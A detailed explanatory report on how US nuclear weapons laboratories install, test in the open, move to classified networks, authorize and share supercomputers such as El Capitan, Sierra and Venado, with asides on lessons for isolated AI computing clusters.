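Livermore fitted the new equipment into about 3.5 acres of already developed land inside its perimeter. Builders had to demolish a parking lot for the substation and move fence lines to leave the required clearance around the new equipment. NNSA expected between 25 and 155 construction workers at a time, about 4,700 truck trips over two years and a 40-day closure of an internal road. It expected no change to the laboratory's security services.

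The analysis does not include the number of workers who needed clearances or escorts, or what these cost. Much of the heavy work was outdoors, on the substation, towers and pipes, where builders did not have to enter a room with classified computers, although work on the floor and the basement transformers was inside the building. The project stayed within its schedule and budget despite any time or expense added by security measures, which suggests that such construction need not be slow or expensive at a guarded site. This evidence is weaker for a project that requires an entire new secure building.

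Classified and unclassified machines can share a building. ServeTheHome's reporter found the unclassified Tuolumne right next to El Capitan. An isolated AI cluster could also share a power and cooling plant with ordinary machines, which would save a lot of money. But the operator would have to protect the plant's controls too, because an attacker could halt the isolated machine by stopping the cooling pumps, even without access to its files.

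### Los Alamos and later additions

Los Alamos went through a similar upgrade before Crossroads arrived. The Next Platform reported that the laboratory's cooling project was projected in 2018 to cost around $100 million, and that it finished ten months early and $20 million under budget. The laboratory intended the new plant to serve later machines too.

Water is a more pressing concern in the New Mexico desert, and Los Alamos cools its computers partly with treated wastewater. The laboratory says that better purification let it recirculate the same water more times, which cut the daily use of an earlier machine, Trinity, from 88,000 gallons to 50,000. It estimated that Crossroads would use 90,000 gallons a day, less than a third of what NNSA expected Livermore's new tower to use.

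Livermore has since replaced its main communications building, which dated from 1985. The new building has 13,000 square feet, three times the area of the old one, with backup power and cooling, and LLNL describes it as the site's main point of entry for networking. Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, said it was needed because of the growth of data science, AI and digital connectivity, and called the old building one of the most significant risks facing the site. The new building adds network capacity for more than 600 buildings but no power for the supercomputers, which still depend on the plant that Livermore finished in 2022.

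## Testing in the open, then moving to the classified side

A new supercomputer contains no secrets, so a laboratory can let people without clearances test and repair it before any weapons work begins. Livermore did this with Sequoia, Sierra and El Capitan, in the same order each time:

1. The vendor installs the machine on an unclassified network.
2. Vendor engineers, laboratory staff and invited scientists run programs on it, report faults and fix them.
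3. Scientists use the working machine for unclassified research.
4. Staff disconnect it from the open network, connect it to the classified one and bring in the weapons codes and data.

The machine then stays on the classified side until it retires.

The laboratories test a new machine in the open first mainly because most of the people who understand its hardware and software work for its suppliers and have no clearance. While the machine is on the open side, these engineers can log in, watch a program fail and send the error logs to colleagues. After it moves to the classified side, only cleared people can look at a fault, and the laboratory has to check the logs for secrets before releasing them.

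Working on a machine at this stage is often unpleasant. According to *Sierra* (Neely 2019), the machine's open period ran from its first start-up, around 1 March 2018, to its move to the classified side, around 20 January 2019. The software was buggy or incomplete, hardware failed at random, and administrators rebooted the machine "on a whim". Scientists sometimes stayed up at night to keep a calculation going. But Neely also called the period "a one-time shot for open science apps", and a team could sometimes have all of Sierra to itself for as long as it could keep the machine running.

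The science also helps to test the machine. In the summer of 2018, Livermore researchers simulated a magnitude 7.0 earthquake on the Hayward Fault, near San Francisco, on Sierra and on Cori, an unclassified machine at another laboratory. Both runs took 10.3 hours, using 85% of Cori's nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer) and 6% of Sierra's. The two machines had different processors and ran different versions of the code, but their values for the peak ground velocity agreed to ten decimal places, so the researchers had a useful result and good evidence that Sierra calculated correctly.

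### El Capitan's year on the open side

El Capitan's compute blades, the trays that hold its processors, arrived from March to May 2024. Livermore's administrators got access in June, and the first users followed through the Collaboration Zone. Livermore accepted the machine in October, and Sandia's programmers started work on the full system in January 2025.

LeGendre and Bertsch's job statistics for the open side end on 16 March 2025. NNSA's *Quarterly Highlights* (2025) dates the move to the end of that month, so the changeover probably took about two weeks. If Livermore uses the $600 million machine for six years, two idle weeks cost about $4 million.

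ASC had set seven technical conditions for declaring El Capitan ready to join the classified environment:

- The vendor has delivered all the hardware.
- Installation is substantially complete.
- The basic system software works.
- The vendor has run its benchmarks and demonstration programs on site.
- Users at all three laboratories know how to get access and support.
- At least three unclassified ASC codes have run on the machine.
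- The machine is ready for connection to the laboratory's own systems.

The program also required a review by the three laboratories, and set a deadline of 30 September 2025 for this and its other requirements. LeGendre and Bertsch wrote their summary in July, four months after the move to the classified side. El Capitan needed a separate written approval to hold secret data.

Besides the acceptance benchmarks already mentioned, HPE ran programs for particle transport, hydrodynamics (the flow of material), the electronic structure of materials and the analysis of large data sets. Particle transport and hydrodynamics are the closest of these to weapons work. Smaller tests covered memory, storage, compilers, messages between nodes and starting Python programs on many nodes at once. LeGendre and Bertsch do not give the results.

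They highlight three of the laboratory's own codes. Ares, a production code about 30 years old, simulated the mixing of two fluids on 2,048 nodes. Marbl, its newer counterpart, simulated an experiment on a shock-driven instability, also on 2,048 nodes. Miranda ran a high-resolution wind tunnel simulation on 4,096 nodes. El Capitan has about 11,000 nodes, so the largest of these demonstrations used just over a third of the machine. According to Sandia News, the laboratories' programmers also launched jobs on 1,000, 4,000 and even 11,000 nodes during this period, the largest of which used nearly the whole machine.

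### How Ares compared with Sierra

Livermore tested Sierra in 2018 with the Ares calculation, which divided a sphere of two mixing fluids into 97.5 billion cells, the largest problem the machine could run at the time. The timings in Hill's *Scaling El Capitan* (2025) are clearer than the "4 times throughput improvement" that LeGendre and Bertsch report, which readers could easily mistake for a calculation that finishes four times sooner.

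| Machine | Nodes used | Seconds per time step |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra | 4,096 | 0.47 |
| El Capitan | 2,048 | 0.24 |

El Capitan finished each step in half the time with half as many nodes, so each node did about four times as much work. Its nodes have more than eight times the peak speed of Sierra's, but the gain in memory speed was much smaller. Both machines have four accelerators per node, and according to Hill, El Capitan's read and write memory 4.2 times as fast as Sierra's. Ares's fourfold gain is close to that ratio, which suggests that the code spends much of its time waiting for data. Marbl gained less, running 2.35 times as fast on an El Capitan node as on a Sierra node in a fusion benchmark.

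The Ares problem took up nearly all of Sierra, but El Capitan has room for five copies at once. If each copy ran at the measured speed, El Capitan would do about ten times as much of this work as Sierra. In 2019, Livermore's director had predicted an average gain of ten times. El Capitan's peak speed is 22 times Sierra's, so a buyer who relied on peak speed would have expected more than twice the estimated improvement.

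### Faults that need thousands of nodes

Some faults rarely or never appear on a small machine. One occurs when a program starts on thousands of nodes at once. Each node searches the shared file system for the libraries and other files the program needs, and together these searches can overwhelm the file system and slow it down for everyone else. Livermore uses a tool called Spindle to find the files and copy them to storage near the nodes. El Capitan is the first machine to run Spindle by default, and LeGendre and Bertsch write that making it reliable enough for this took a good deal of work.

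Bad nodes also matter more in large jobs. In many simulations, every node has to wait for the slowest one before the next step can begin. If each node independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of running badly, a job on 1,000 nodes has about a 10% chance of including a bad one, and a job on 10,000 nodes has about a 63% chance. Hill attributed an odd Ares result at about 8,000 nodes to a probable bad node, and a slowdown in Marbl at about 10,000 nodes to a known problem with messages between pairs of nodes.

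Livermore had run into the same difficulty with Sierra. Black, Bertsch and colleagues write in *Sierra Center of Excellence* (2019) that many performance problems are hard to reproduce at smaller scales. They also report that classification and export controls hampered repairs by restricting the sharing of full codes, so suppliers worked largely from mini-apps like those that bidders use. Teams with a public mini-app got help quickly, but others struggled to get support early on. One team with a code in Fortran, an older programming language, spent almost two years reporting more than 60 problems before its full program would compile for Sierra's accelerators. This took so long partly because it was hard to extract a small example of each fault from a large program.

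The open period doesn't remove every fault. Sandia's programmers ran into new problems as they increased the number of nodes in early 2025, and they were still working on the codes' speed after El Capitan moved to the classified side. They had at most eleven weeks with the whole machine before the move.

### The smaller machines that stay outside

Livermore keeps a smaller machine of the same design on the open side after the large one moves to the classified side. El Capitan's main counterpart, Tuolumne, has 1,152 nodes and about 10% of El Capitan's peak speed, while RZAdams, in the Restricted Zone, has 128 nodes and about 1%. Sierra's main counterpart was Lassen. I-Connect007's *Sierra Reaches Higher Altitudes, Takes No. 2 Spot on List* put Lassen at about one-sixth of Sierra's size, and Livermore later listed it at 18% of Sierra's peak speed.

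Programmers use these machines to develop and test the unclassified parts of their codes. Before El Capitan was ready, Tuolumne gave them their first access to more than a handful of the new nodes (Draeger 2025, *El Capitan Update*). Livermore also has a small test system, Hetchy, where it planned to try software updates before they reached El Capitan.

Sandia National Laboratories has bought its own machines that match Sierra and El Capitan. Its Vortex machine was compatible with Sierra, so a program compiled for one could run on the other. Sandia tested one of its codes on Vortex every night and ran it successfully on Sierra. For the current generation, it has El Dorado, a smaller machine with El Capitan's architecture.

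Scientists who lose access to the large machine can also move to the open ones. *Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces* (Clark, Hanlon and colleagues, 2025) describes six hours in which the team had El Capitan to itself. The team included people from AMD, its competitor Nvidia, and research institutes in Germany and Switzerland. They were calculating the force between protons and neutrons from the theory of the quarks inside them. The work splits into independent tasks of eight nodes each, and they ran up to 1,344 tasks at once on 10,752 nodes. The six hours produced a good fraction of the data the project needed.

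El Capitan then moved to the classified side, and the team continued on Tuolumne. The team can still do such work there, but six hours' worth on that many El Capitan nodes takes about 56 hours on all of Tuolumne. A single simulation too big for Tuolumne's memory would have to run elsewhere. Clark and colleagues had also made their code's main calculation up to three times as fast on other supercomputers, but they could not include the improvement in their El Capitan runs.

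Even the open machines have some restrictions on publication. In its user guide, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asks anyone who uses pre-release software on these machines to submit papers and presentations for review before making them public.

A tenth-size copy cannot reproduce a fault that appears only with 8,000 or more nodes. Since March 2025, El Capitan has been the only machine of its design at Livermore with that many nodes, so cleared staff have to find such faults on the classified side. They can then try to reproduce the cause in a small unclassified program to show the supplier.

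### Sequoia's move in 2013 and Venado's in 2025

Sequoia followed the same path a decade earlier. IBM delivered it and Livermore put it into operation in early 2012. In April 2013, NNSA announced that Sequoia had completed its transition to classified work. In the meantime, according to Johnston's *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work* (2013), NNSA researchers and IBM's computer scientists fixed bugs and tuned the system. Los Alamos researchers simulated turbulence, and a Sandia group studied the metal tantalum. A Livermore team used all 1,572,864 of Sequoia's processor cores to simulate powerful lasers striking plasma.

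Livermore and IBM scientists had also used Sequoia to simulate the electrical signals of a human heart. After the move, they continued the work on Vulcan, an unclassified machine of the same type with a quarter of Sequoia's speed.

Venado spent its year in the open mostly on productive research. Los Alamos held the machine's ribbon-cutting in April 2024, and the laboratory's scientists then used it for projects such as training AI models to predict how atoms in a material push and pull on one another. According to the laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), they could build a new model on Venado within 24 hours, compared with weeks on earlier machines. One group was working with a German research center towards a single model for all materials.

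In January 2025 the laboratory announced that Venado would move to a classified network, where it would later run OpenAI's models. The move was under way by May. Mark Chadwick, who oversees simulation and computation at Los Alamos, said the laboratory had always planned to move Venado, and that it had happened quickly "because of the incredible pace of innovation in AI". In October 2025 the laboratory said it expected Vision, its next machine for unclassified research, to be in operation in 2027. Even if Vision arrives on schedule, Los Alamos researchers doing unclassified work will have waited more than a year and a half for a replacement, whereas those at Livermore could move straight to Tuolumne.

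### Whether open periods are getting shorter

| Machine | Open use begins | Move to the classified side | Months between | Main open counterpart (share of peak speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | early 2012 | April 2013 | 13–15 | Vulcan (25%) |
| Sierra | March 2018 | January 2019 | 10–11 | Lassen (18%) |
| Venado | April 2024 | about May 2025 | about 12 | none |
| El Capitan | June 2024 | March 2025 | 9–10 | Tuolumne (10%) |

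Livermore's open periods have become somewhat shorter since Sequoia, but three machines are too few to establish a trend. The periods are also counted from different points, Sierra's from its first start-up and El Capitan's from the month when administrators got access. El Capitan spent a full year on the open side if the count begins when its first blades arrived. The time between acceptance and the move to the classified side grew from about three months for Sierra to five for El Capitan.

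Mission's open period may be even shorter. Los Alamos plans to accept the machine in August or September 2027 and begin classified work the same year, which leaves at most four months for open work after acceptance. That schedule could slip, as El Capitan's did. Once Mission moves to classified work, Vision, which uses the same Nvidia platform, could take over much of the unclassified research and debugging.

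The evidence that more computing is becoming classified is stronger, though it depends on what one counts. In May 2017 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2017) listed 14 unclassified systems with a combined peak of 12 petaflop/s. Sequoia, a classified system, had a peak of 20 petaflop/s by itself, so the classified share of computing power was at least 63%. That share had reached 88% by the time of the later summary, almost entirely because of El Capitan. However, the later summary still listed more unclassified systems than classified ones, 13 against 10. Open science at Livermore also had much more computing power than before, since the combined peak of the unclassified systems was 32 times what it had been in 2017.

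The open counterparts have become smaller relative to the classified flagships. Sierra had between five and six times as many nodes as Lassen, its open counterpart, and El Capitan has nearly ten times as many as Tuolumne. Although Tuolumne is more than 50 times as fast as Vulcan, it is much smaller relative to its generation's flagship than Vulcan was. This makes faults that appear at full scale harder to study in the open.

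Venado is the clearest case of a machine leaving open science early, and Chadwick's explanation suggests that demand for AI on the classified side hastened the move. Newer purchases point the same way, but less clearly. Livermore's Lynx cluster, which entered production in June 2026, will handle some classified work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026). Los Alamos, however, is buying separate new machines for open and classified work.

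### How long to wait before the move

A longer open period gives suppliers more time to fix faults while they can still work on the machine directly, and gives outside scientists more time to use it before they permanently lose access. It also delays the work that NNSA bought the machine for. The five months between El Capitan's acceptance and its move are about 7% of a six-year working life.

By August 2025, Livermore's designers had used El Capitan for the annual assessment of the stockpile, completing sets of three-dimensional simulations at medium resolution and several more at high resolution. Those results would have come too late for the assessment if Livermore had kept the machine in the open until the readiness deadline at the end of September.

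Waiting also increases the machine's exposure. During its open period, El Capitan was in the zone that outside users can generally reach from the internet, and many people without clearances worked on it. The laboratory also let a ServeTheHome reporter take photographs before the classified mission began. Someone with access could have studied the machine's weaknesses or left hidden code behind, although it held no weapons data to steal. Erasing the disks and reinstalling the software would remove most such code, but code in a component's firmware could survive. A shorter open period would give an attacker less time, though it wouldn't remove the risk from the factory and the supply chain.

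On balance, the laboratories' choice looks sensible. A new machine is certain to have faults, and they are expensive to fix after the move. An attack during the months of open testing is only a possibility, and the air gap would limit what any hidden code could send out. An AI company could test an isolated cluster in the same way before loading any valuable weights. But it would have more reason to hurry than the laboratories do, because its competitors would keep buying newer chips.

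## Authorizing a machine to hold nuclear secrets

Before a supercomputer can hold weapons data, a federal official has to accept the risk in writing. This acceptance is called an authorization to operate, or accreditation in older documents. It covers a specific system holding specific data, used as its security plan describes. The official can grant it despite known weaknesses if the work seems worth the remaining risk, and is accountable for the decision.

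### The rules in force in 2026

DOE's *Department of Energy Cybersecurity Program* (Order 205.1D, 2024) sets the main requirements. It applies to all the department's computers and adds rules for national security systems, a federal category that includes every classified DOE system. For these systems, DOE must follow the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body. CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (Instruction 1253, 2022) sets minimum standards for rating a system and choosing its protections. It builds on the Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a sequence of steps that civilian agencies also follow.

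NNSA's own supplement for the weapons sites, *SD 205.1, Baseline Cybersecurity Program* (2017), combined the DOE, CNSS and NIST requirements into one program. NNSA has since replaced it with SD 205.1A, although its website still labels the 2017 version "Current". NNSA drafted the new version after an outside review of its compliance with federal rules, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA Plans to Finalize New Cybersecurity Directive in April, Agency Tells GAO*. DOE (2025) added SD 205.1A to the Los Alamos contract in January 2025.

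In August 2026, DOE Order 470.7, *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), replaced eight earlier orders and changed the rules on guards, rooms and classified documents. One of the eight was the 2021 physical protection order. Golden (2023) reports in *Physical Protection* that a team of federal and contractor specialists worked on that order for more than two years and received over 2,500 comments. The new order leaves more to each site's security plan and contract.

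| Document | Current version | What it replaced |
|---|---|---|
| CNSS Instruction 1253 | July 2022 | 2014 edition |
| DOE Order 205.1D | April 2024 | Order 205.1C |
| NNSA SD 205.1A | Change 1, April 2025 | SD 205.1 of 2017 |
| DOE Order 470.7 | August 2026 | Eight orders, including 471.6 (information security) and 473.1A (physical protection) |

DOE issued Order 470.7 during a much wider revision of its directives. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reports that DOE revised or cancelled about 58 directives in the first phase, 34 of which were in Berkeley's own contract. DOE's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) presents the changes as a way to give scientists more time for their work while keeping rigorous security standards. The changes probably make the public rules less useful to an outsider who wants to copy the laboratories'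 practice, because site plans and contracts now settle more of the details.

Contractors follow the versions of orders in their contracts, which may not be the latest, and a cancelled order stays in effect at a laboratory until somebody changes the contract. Order 205.1D entered the Los Alamos contract in October 2024, five months after its approval, according to DOE (2025). An order on managing the security program took thirteen months to enter that contract, according to DOE (2026), and DOE cancelled the order less than seven months later. Updates can also be quick. *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* shows that Fermilab, a physics laboratory, switched to Order 470.7 on 18 August 2026, thirteen days after DOE approved it. Fermilab's contract kept Order 205.1D.

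Some guides to authorizing contractors' classified systems describe the Defense Department's process, but the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's manual for defense contractors (DCSA, 2020) does not govern the weapons laboratories.

### From rating the data to signing the approval

Staff first establish what data the system will hold and how secret they are. They then rate the harm a failure could do as low, moderate or high for confidentiality (somebody reads the data), integrity (somebody alters them) and availability (users can't get at them). CNSS keeps these three ratings separate, whereas ordinary federal systems take the highest of the three as their overall rating. A machine for weapons simulation might rate high on confidentiality and integrity but lower on availability, because a day's outage would only delay a calculation. The laboratory could then spend less on backup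 systems without weakening its protection against theft.

The ratings are used to choose a list of controls, or safeguards, from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. One such control is locking an account after repeated failed logins. An "overlay" adjusts the list for a particular kind of system. NRC's *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents*, a reading list from the civilian nuclear regulator, includes an overlay for classified systems.

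A laboratory can adapt the list to its own risks, but only the head of the agency may exempt a national security system from encryption or from multifactor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. DOE also forbids authorizing any new national security system that lacks approved encryption.

A new supercomputer can inherit controls that already protect the site, such as guards, fences, alarms and a central login service, so its security plan only has to show that they cover the new machine. This should save Livermore considerable work when it replaces one classified machine with another in the same building. But a fault in a shared control affects every system that relies on it.

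The laboratory describes all of this in a system security plan. The plan sets the system's boundary, meaning the computers, storage and terminals that the authorization covers, and explains how each control works there. If the system connects to another, the two owners must have a written agreement and review it periodically. The laboratory must also have plans for breakdowns and security incidents, and test them every year.

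Assessors then compare the plan with the actual machine. They read its settings, question its administrators and try to do things that the controls should prevent. DOE requires penetration tests of some systems, in which specialists try to break in, and exercises in which one team attacks while another defends. The authorizing official receives the results of these exercises. DOE also invites the public to report flaws in its internet-facing systems, but not in national security systems. The independent researchers who find many of the flaws in public websites therefore do not help find flaws in classified machines.

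When testing reveals a weakness, the laboratory can fix it or reduce its effect, enter it in a "plan of action and milestones" with dates for the remaining work, or write a letter accepting the risk. If a problem will take 30 days or more to close, its plan also goes into a department-wide repository. The official who signs the authorization is accepting the specific problems recorded.

The official can then approve the system, with or without conditions, or refuse. A conditional approval might let work begin while staff finish installing a logging tool. Once the laboratory has met the conditions, it receives an unrestricted authorization for the rest of the original term.

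After that, staff monitor the system and its users, and update the risk register every quarter. Everyone who logs in must accept a notice that the government may record and search anything they do there, and that they have no reasonable expectation of privacy. The authorization lasts until it expires or a significant change requires a new one. DOE allows extensions of up to a year, for reasons that include planning for disposal and replacing major equipment. An old machine kept running while its successor starts up, as Sierra was, might qualify. A system can also move to "ongoing authorization", in which the official relies on continuous monitoring instead of a full review at fixed intervals.

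### Who runs the machine and who reports on it

The authorizing official must be a federal employee. DOE requires the official to complete training within 60 days of appointment and every year afterwards. The official approves the plans, accepts the remaining risk and decides which changes need a new authorization. NNSA's *SD 200.1, Information Resources Management* gave the agency's chief information officer responsibility for all its information technology, including national security systems. NNSA has since updated that directive. DOE's intelligence office authorizes the department's intelligence systems.

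The company that manages the laboratory runs the machine and appoints the information system security officer, who makes sure that the controls are in place and that staff can detect a breach and recover from it. If the government runs the system itself, the authorizing official appoints the officer.

Under Order 205.1D, the company must also maintain an "assurance system" that gives federal overseers figures on its cybersecurity. DOE expects contractors to regularly assess and report how well they meet its security requirements. Federal officials therefore get much of their information about a classified computer from the company whose work they are judging.

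That company may have a financial reason to hurry. In its August 2024 plan for the computing program, NNSA listed El Capitan's readiness as a milestone for 30 March 2025, although it later extended the date to September. NNSA considers such expectations when it decides a contractor's performance rating and fee. A manager under pressure to meet a milestone might understate a security problem. That risk is a good reason to have someone else sign the authorization, though it doesn't show that anyone at Livermore understated a problem.

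DOE has several ways to limit this conflict of interest. It calls accepting security risk "a fundamental federal responsibility", so the contractor can't approve its own risks. DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments inspects cybersecurity independently of the program that wants the machine. Once a federal security official approves a site security plan, the plan has the force of a DOE order, and a contractor that violates it can face a civil penalty. How well these checks work depends on whether federal staff have the time and expertise to question what the contractor tells them. A later chapter covers audits, which give some evidence on this.

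### Guards, locked rooms, logins and stray signals

NNSA sites plan their physical protection around a "design-basis threat", an official description of the attackers they should expect. The contractor analyzes how well its defenses would work against these attackers, and a federal security official approves the resulting plan.

DOE sets aside "limited areas" for classified work. Barriers and entry checks keep out anyone who has neither the right clearance nor an escort. Inside a limited area, a laboratory can use a vault-type room, which has a combination lock and an alarm that detects entry or movement. A supercomputer has to keep running overnight with its data in place, so the room has to secure it the way a safe secures classified documents at the end of the day.

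DOE requires users to log in with a government identity card or an equally strong credential. It rules out codes sent by text message and approval prompts on a phone, because an attacker can trick someone into sharing the code or approving the prompt. DOE bars systems that require the stronger login from demanding special characters in passwords or regular password changes. Each user and program should also have only the privileges its work requires.

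DOE requires national security systems to encrypt data in storage and on the network, using methods approved by the National Security Agency. Even behind an air gap, encryption protects the contents of a stolen disk. It does much less against someone with a valid login, because the system decrypts the files for that person.

DOE requires an inventory and encryption standards for government laptops and phones, and encourages sites to reduce the risk from removable drives. Staff traveling to sensitive countries are briefed before they leave, and sites must set rules on when travelers should take a loaned device. A phone is also a risk in a classified room because it contains a camera, a microphone and several radios. DOE's security office sets policy for bringing in phones and similar electronic devices, which count as "controlled articles".

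The laboratory uses media accounting to keep track of removable disks and tapes. It gives each item a number and a responsible person, then periodically checks the items against the list. A missing disk may go unnoticed until the next check, and the check can't detect a copy made on an unlisted disk. Separate rules cover the destruction of media when a machine is retired.

Electronic equipment also gives off weak signals through the air and along its wiring. Someone nearby with a sensitive receiver may be able to reconstruct part of the information the equipment is handling. TEMPEST is the government's name for this problem and for the defenses against it, which include shielding, electrical filters and distance from places an outsider could reach. DOE handles it in a technical security program that also covers wireless networks, protected cable routes for classified data, and searches for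 hidden listening devices. A designated program or security authority must accept any remaining risk in writing.

Most of these measures protect against outsiders and stolen equipment. A cleared employee with a valid card can walk past the guards and log in, so the laboratory has to rely on need-to-know limits and monitoring what people do. A site that copied only the visible measures, such as the fence and the air gap, would have little protection against its own staff.

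### Which changes need a fresh decision

DOE does not list the changes that require a new authorization, so the authorizing official for a machine like El Capitan must judge whether a change to the system or its surroundings is significant enough. NIST's guide to the framework gives examples of changes that may qualify, including a new or upgraded operating system, a new hardware platform and changes to encryption.

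El Capitan's operating system is the laboratories' own version of Linux, which needs frequent small patches. If the security plan already explains how staff test and install these, a routine patch shouldn't need another signature. A different operating system probably would, and so might a major release that changed how users log in or how the machine records their actions.

For **new storage**, the main consideration is where the system's boundary lies. Adding disks of an approved type to an existing storage system in the same room mostly means updating the inventory and checking the encryption. A new file system shared with other classified machines is a larger change, because people without an El Capitan account might be able to reach its data. The owners would need to revise the plan and any agreements about connecting the systems, and the official might well want a new assessment.

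An AI service can fall anywhere on this scale. LLNL offers its users ready-made language models inside each network zone, including the classified one. A user requests an access key, which expires after 30 days, and can then enter data up to the level the zone permits. The computer needs no new authorization, because the laboratory has already reviewed the service.

Under LLNL's guide, a user who wants to run a different model on the center's computers first has to check its exact version, country of origin, license and the source of its training data. The user also has to check the file format, because some formats can run hidden code when a program loads them. DOE bans models from the Chinese company DeepSeek from its equipment. For other models, a user who is unsure at any point has to stop and ask the security officer. Approval can be withdrawn later, and users who run their own models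 are responsible for noticing when this happens.

LLNL tells users who want to share the model with colleagues to stop and consult either the security officer or a specialist group at the computing center, because a shared service needs its own login checks, access limits and logs. If a model is connected to databases or to tools that can change files, its access should be read-only by default, and a person should approve any destructive action. A security officer's approval of a model is a smaller step than a new authorization for the computer, but a shared service with access to many users' files could require both.

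DOE sets no deadline for the authorizing official's decision, and LLNL's guide gives no time frame for a security officer's review. El Capitan suggests a rough upper limit of five months for a whole machine, since Livermore moved it to the classified side five months after accepting it. Waiting for authorization may have added no delay at all, because testing continued during those months. A laboratory can avoid most of any such delay by writing the plan and testing the controls while the machine is still on the open side.

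## Sharing one machine among three laboratories

El Capitan is in California, but scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia also use it for weapons work. Venado, at Los Alamos, runs AI models for all three laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes its next classified machine, Mission, as a shared resource too, and now expects it to start classified production in 2028. The laboratories' classified computing therefore spans several sites joined by long-distance links.

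### How the laboratories built a long-distance network

In 2000 the laboratories could either buy a very large computer for every site or give everyone access to the few they had. *Energy links supercomputers* (Jackson 2000) quotes Rich Gay of Sandia on their choice: "Rather than spend money replicating them, we want to build communications." The resulting program, DisCom, concentrated on distance computing, in which a user runs a job on one faraway machine. Spreading a single weapons simulation over several sites would have worked badly because the processors running it exchange data constantly, and Sandia's engineers later measured delays of 30 to 40 milliseconds between New Mexico and California.

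| Period | Line speed | Carriers | Encryption devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 155 megabits/s | AT&T, TeleRio | not named |
| 2001–2005 | 2.5 gigabits/s | AT&T, TeleRio, Qwest | Ultra Fastlane |
| From May 2006 | 10 gigabits/s | Qwest | four 1-gigabit TACLANEs per site |
| From fiscal year 2023 | 100 gigabits/s | not named | not named |

The first row comes from Jackson. The next two draw on Hu and Tolendino's *Network Protocol Changes Can Improve DisCom WAN Performance* (2005) and Naegle's *Sandia HPC Network Infrastructure* (2008). The last comes from NNSA's *ASC Implementation Plan for FY24*.

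The 2006 network joined four sites, since Sandia has one in New Mexico and one in California. It had four times the capacity of the old network and cost half as much. Its individual links were much less reliable than the older ones, and Qwest had great trouble locating faults. But the main links formed a ring, so traffic could go the other way around when one failed, and Naegle rated the network's overall reliability as excellent.

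For years the encryption devices limited speed more than the lines did. Each site sent its classified data through four encryptors of 1 gigabit a second, so it could use at most 4 of the 10 gigabits a second it leased. Encryption also makes packets longer, and a packet that becomes too long for the network has to be split. In Naegle's tests of a newer encryptor, splitting packets cut the speed from 9.48 gigabits a second to 680 kilobits, a factor of about 14,000. According to NNSA, Los Alamos and Livermore had to restart recent encryptors on a parallel unclassified network every 7 to 10 days to avoid losing data, and specialists took months to solve the problem.

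Distance also slows transfers. A computer can send only a limited amount of data before it must wait for the other end to confirm receipt. Wertz, Tolendino and colleagues calculated in *Comparing Large File Transfer Methodologies on the 10-Gigabit ASC WAN* that a sender needs 5 megabytes in transit to fill a 1-gigabit path with a 40-millisecond round trip. At 100 gigabits, the same delay requires 500 megabytes. The laboratories use a program that splits a large file over several connections, which can run through different encryptors. In 2008 it typically moved 200 megabytes a second, about 40% of what the four encryptors could carry.

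A simulation on thousands of nodes often wrote one output file per node. Some users sent these small files separately instead of combining them, which this program did not handle well. Hu and Tolendino found that in the busiest hour of August 2004, traffic between Sandia's New Mexico site and Livermore averaged only about a quarter of the available capacity.

The computers have since far outgrown the network. Sandia's rule of thumb in 2000 was a gigabit a second of network capacity for every trillion operations a second of computing. By that rule, El Capitan would need about 28,000 times the network's present 100 gigabits a second. Copying the full contents of El Capitan's 5.43 petabytes of memory to another site would take five days at the network's full speed. Remote users therefore have a strong reason to leave large results at Livermore and analyze them there.

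### A remote session from start to finish

A Sandia engineer who has a Q clearance and wants to use El Capitan for a classified calculation still needs an account. Requests for remote accounts go through SARAPE, a web application that lists the machines and services each user may request.

The engineer then goes to a room approved for classified work, leaving any phone outside, and logs in at a terminal on Sandia's classified network. This first login is local. The laboratories use a login system called Kerberos, in which a server checks the user's identity and issues a temporary electronic ticket that other computers accept in place of a password.

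Between laboratories, this works only if one site agrees to trust tickets or credentials issued by another. An older version of LLNL's access page describes such an arrangement for classified systems, in which Livermore users could log in to machines at Los Alamos and Sandia without entering another password. Livermore has also issued its own login tokens to users elsewhere, and new users have had to wait for one to arrive by mail.

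Sandia National Laboratories' *For LLNL Users* gives a more detailed procedure for the restricted unclassified network. A Livermore user must log in to a gateway with a PIN and a hardware key from Sandia, then enter a one-day password from Livermore to get a ticket, before connecting to a particular machine. NNSA wants to remove steps like these and says it aims to make remote use feel as close as possible to local use. Differences between the laboratories' security systems have slowed this work. At the end of fiscal year 2024, Livermore and Sandia had agreed on how to set up automatic trust between two of their unclassified systems, but still had to change Sandia's login system and write a formal agreement.

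Once Livermore accepts the login, the engineer's commands travel over the encrypted link. Each encryptor has a readable side, called "red", and a scrambled side, called "black". The carrier handles only black traffic, though it can still cut the connection or see how much data is moving.

The engineer connects to a login node, a computer that many people share for editing files and preparing work. Running a large calculation there would slow everyone down, so the engineer submits it to Flux, the software that assigns El Capitan's nodes to jobs. Flux starts the job when enough nodes are free and its turn has come.

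Afterwards the engineer can leave the results in Livermore's storage or copy them to Sandia. If the results stay at Livermore, the engineer can view them through a graphical desktop that runs on the laboratory's servers and sends only the picture to the engineer's screen. This takes far less network capacity than moving the data, though a distant user may notice a delay. Moving a file to an unclassified network requires a separate procedure.

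### Who gets time on El Capitan

ASC allocates time on its largest machines through Advanced Technology Computing Campaigns. For each campaign, projects at the three laboratories apply for part of a machine's time, and ASC weighs their requests against one another. Livermore's account staff then set up "banks", allotments of computing time that a project's jobs draw on. The laboratories can agree to put urgent work first, and they report their use of the machines to headquarters every quarter.

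For El Capitan, ASC's leaders agreed to a new version of this process. LeGendre and Bertsch say it is meant to let regular users get time with less overhead, but they don't give its rules or each laboratory's share of the machine.

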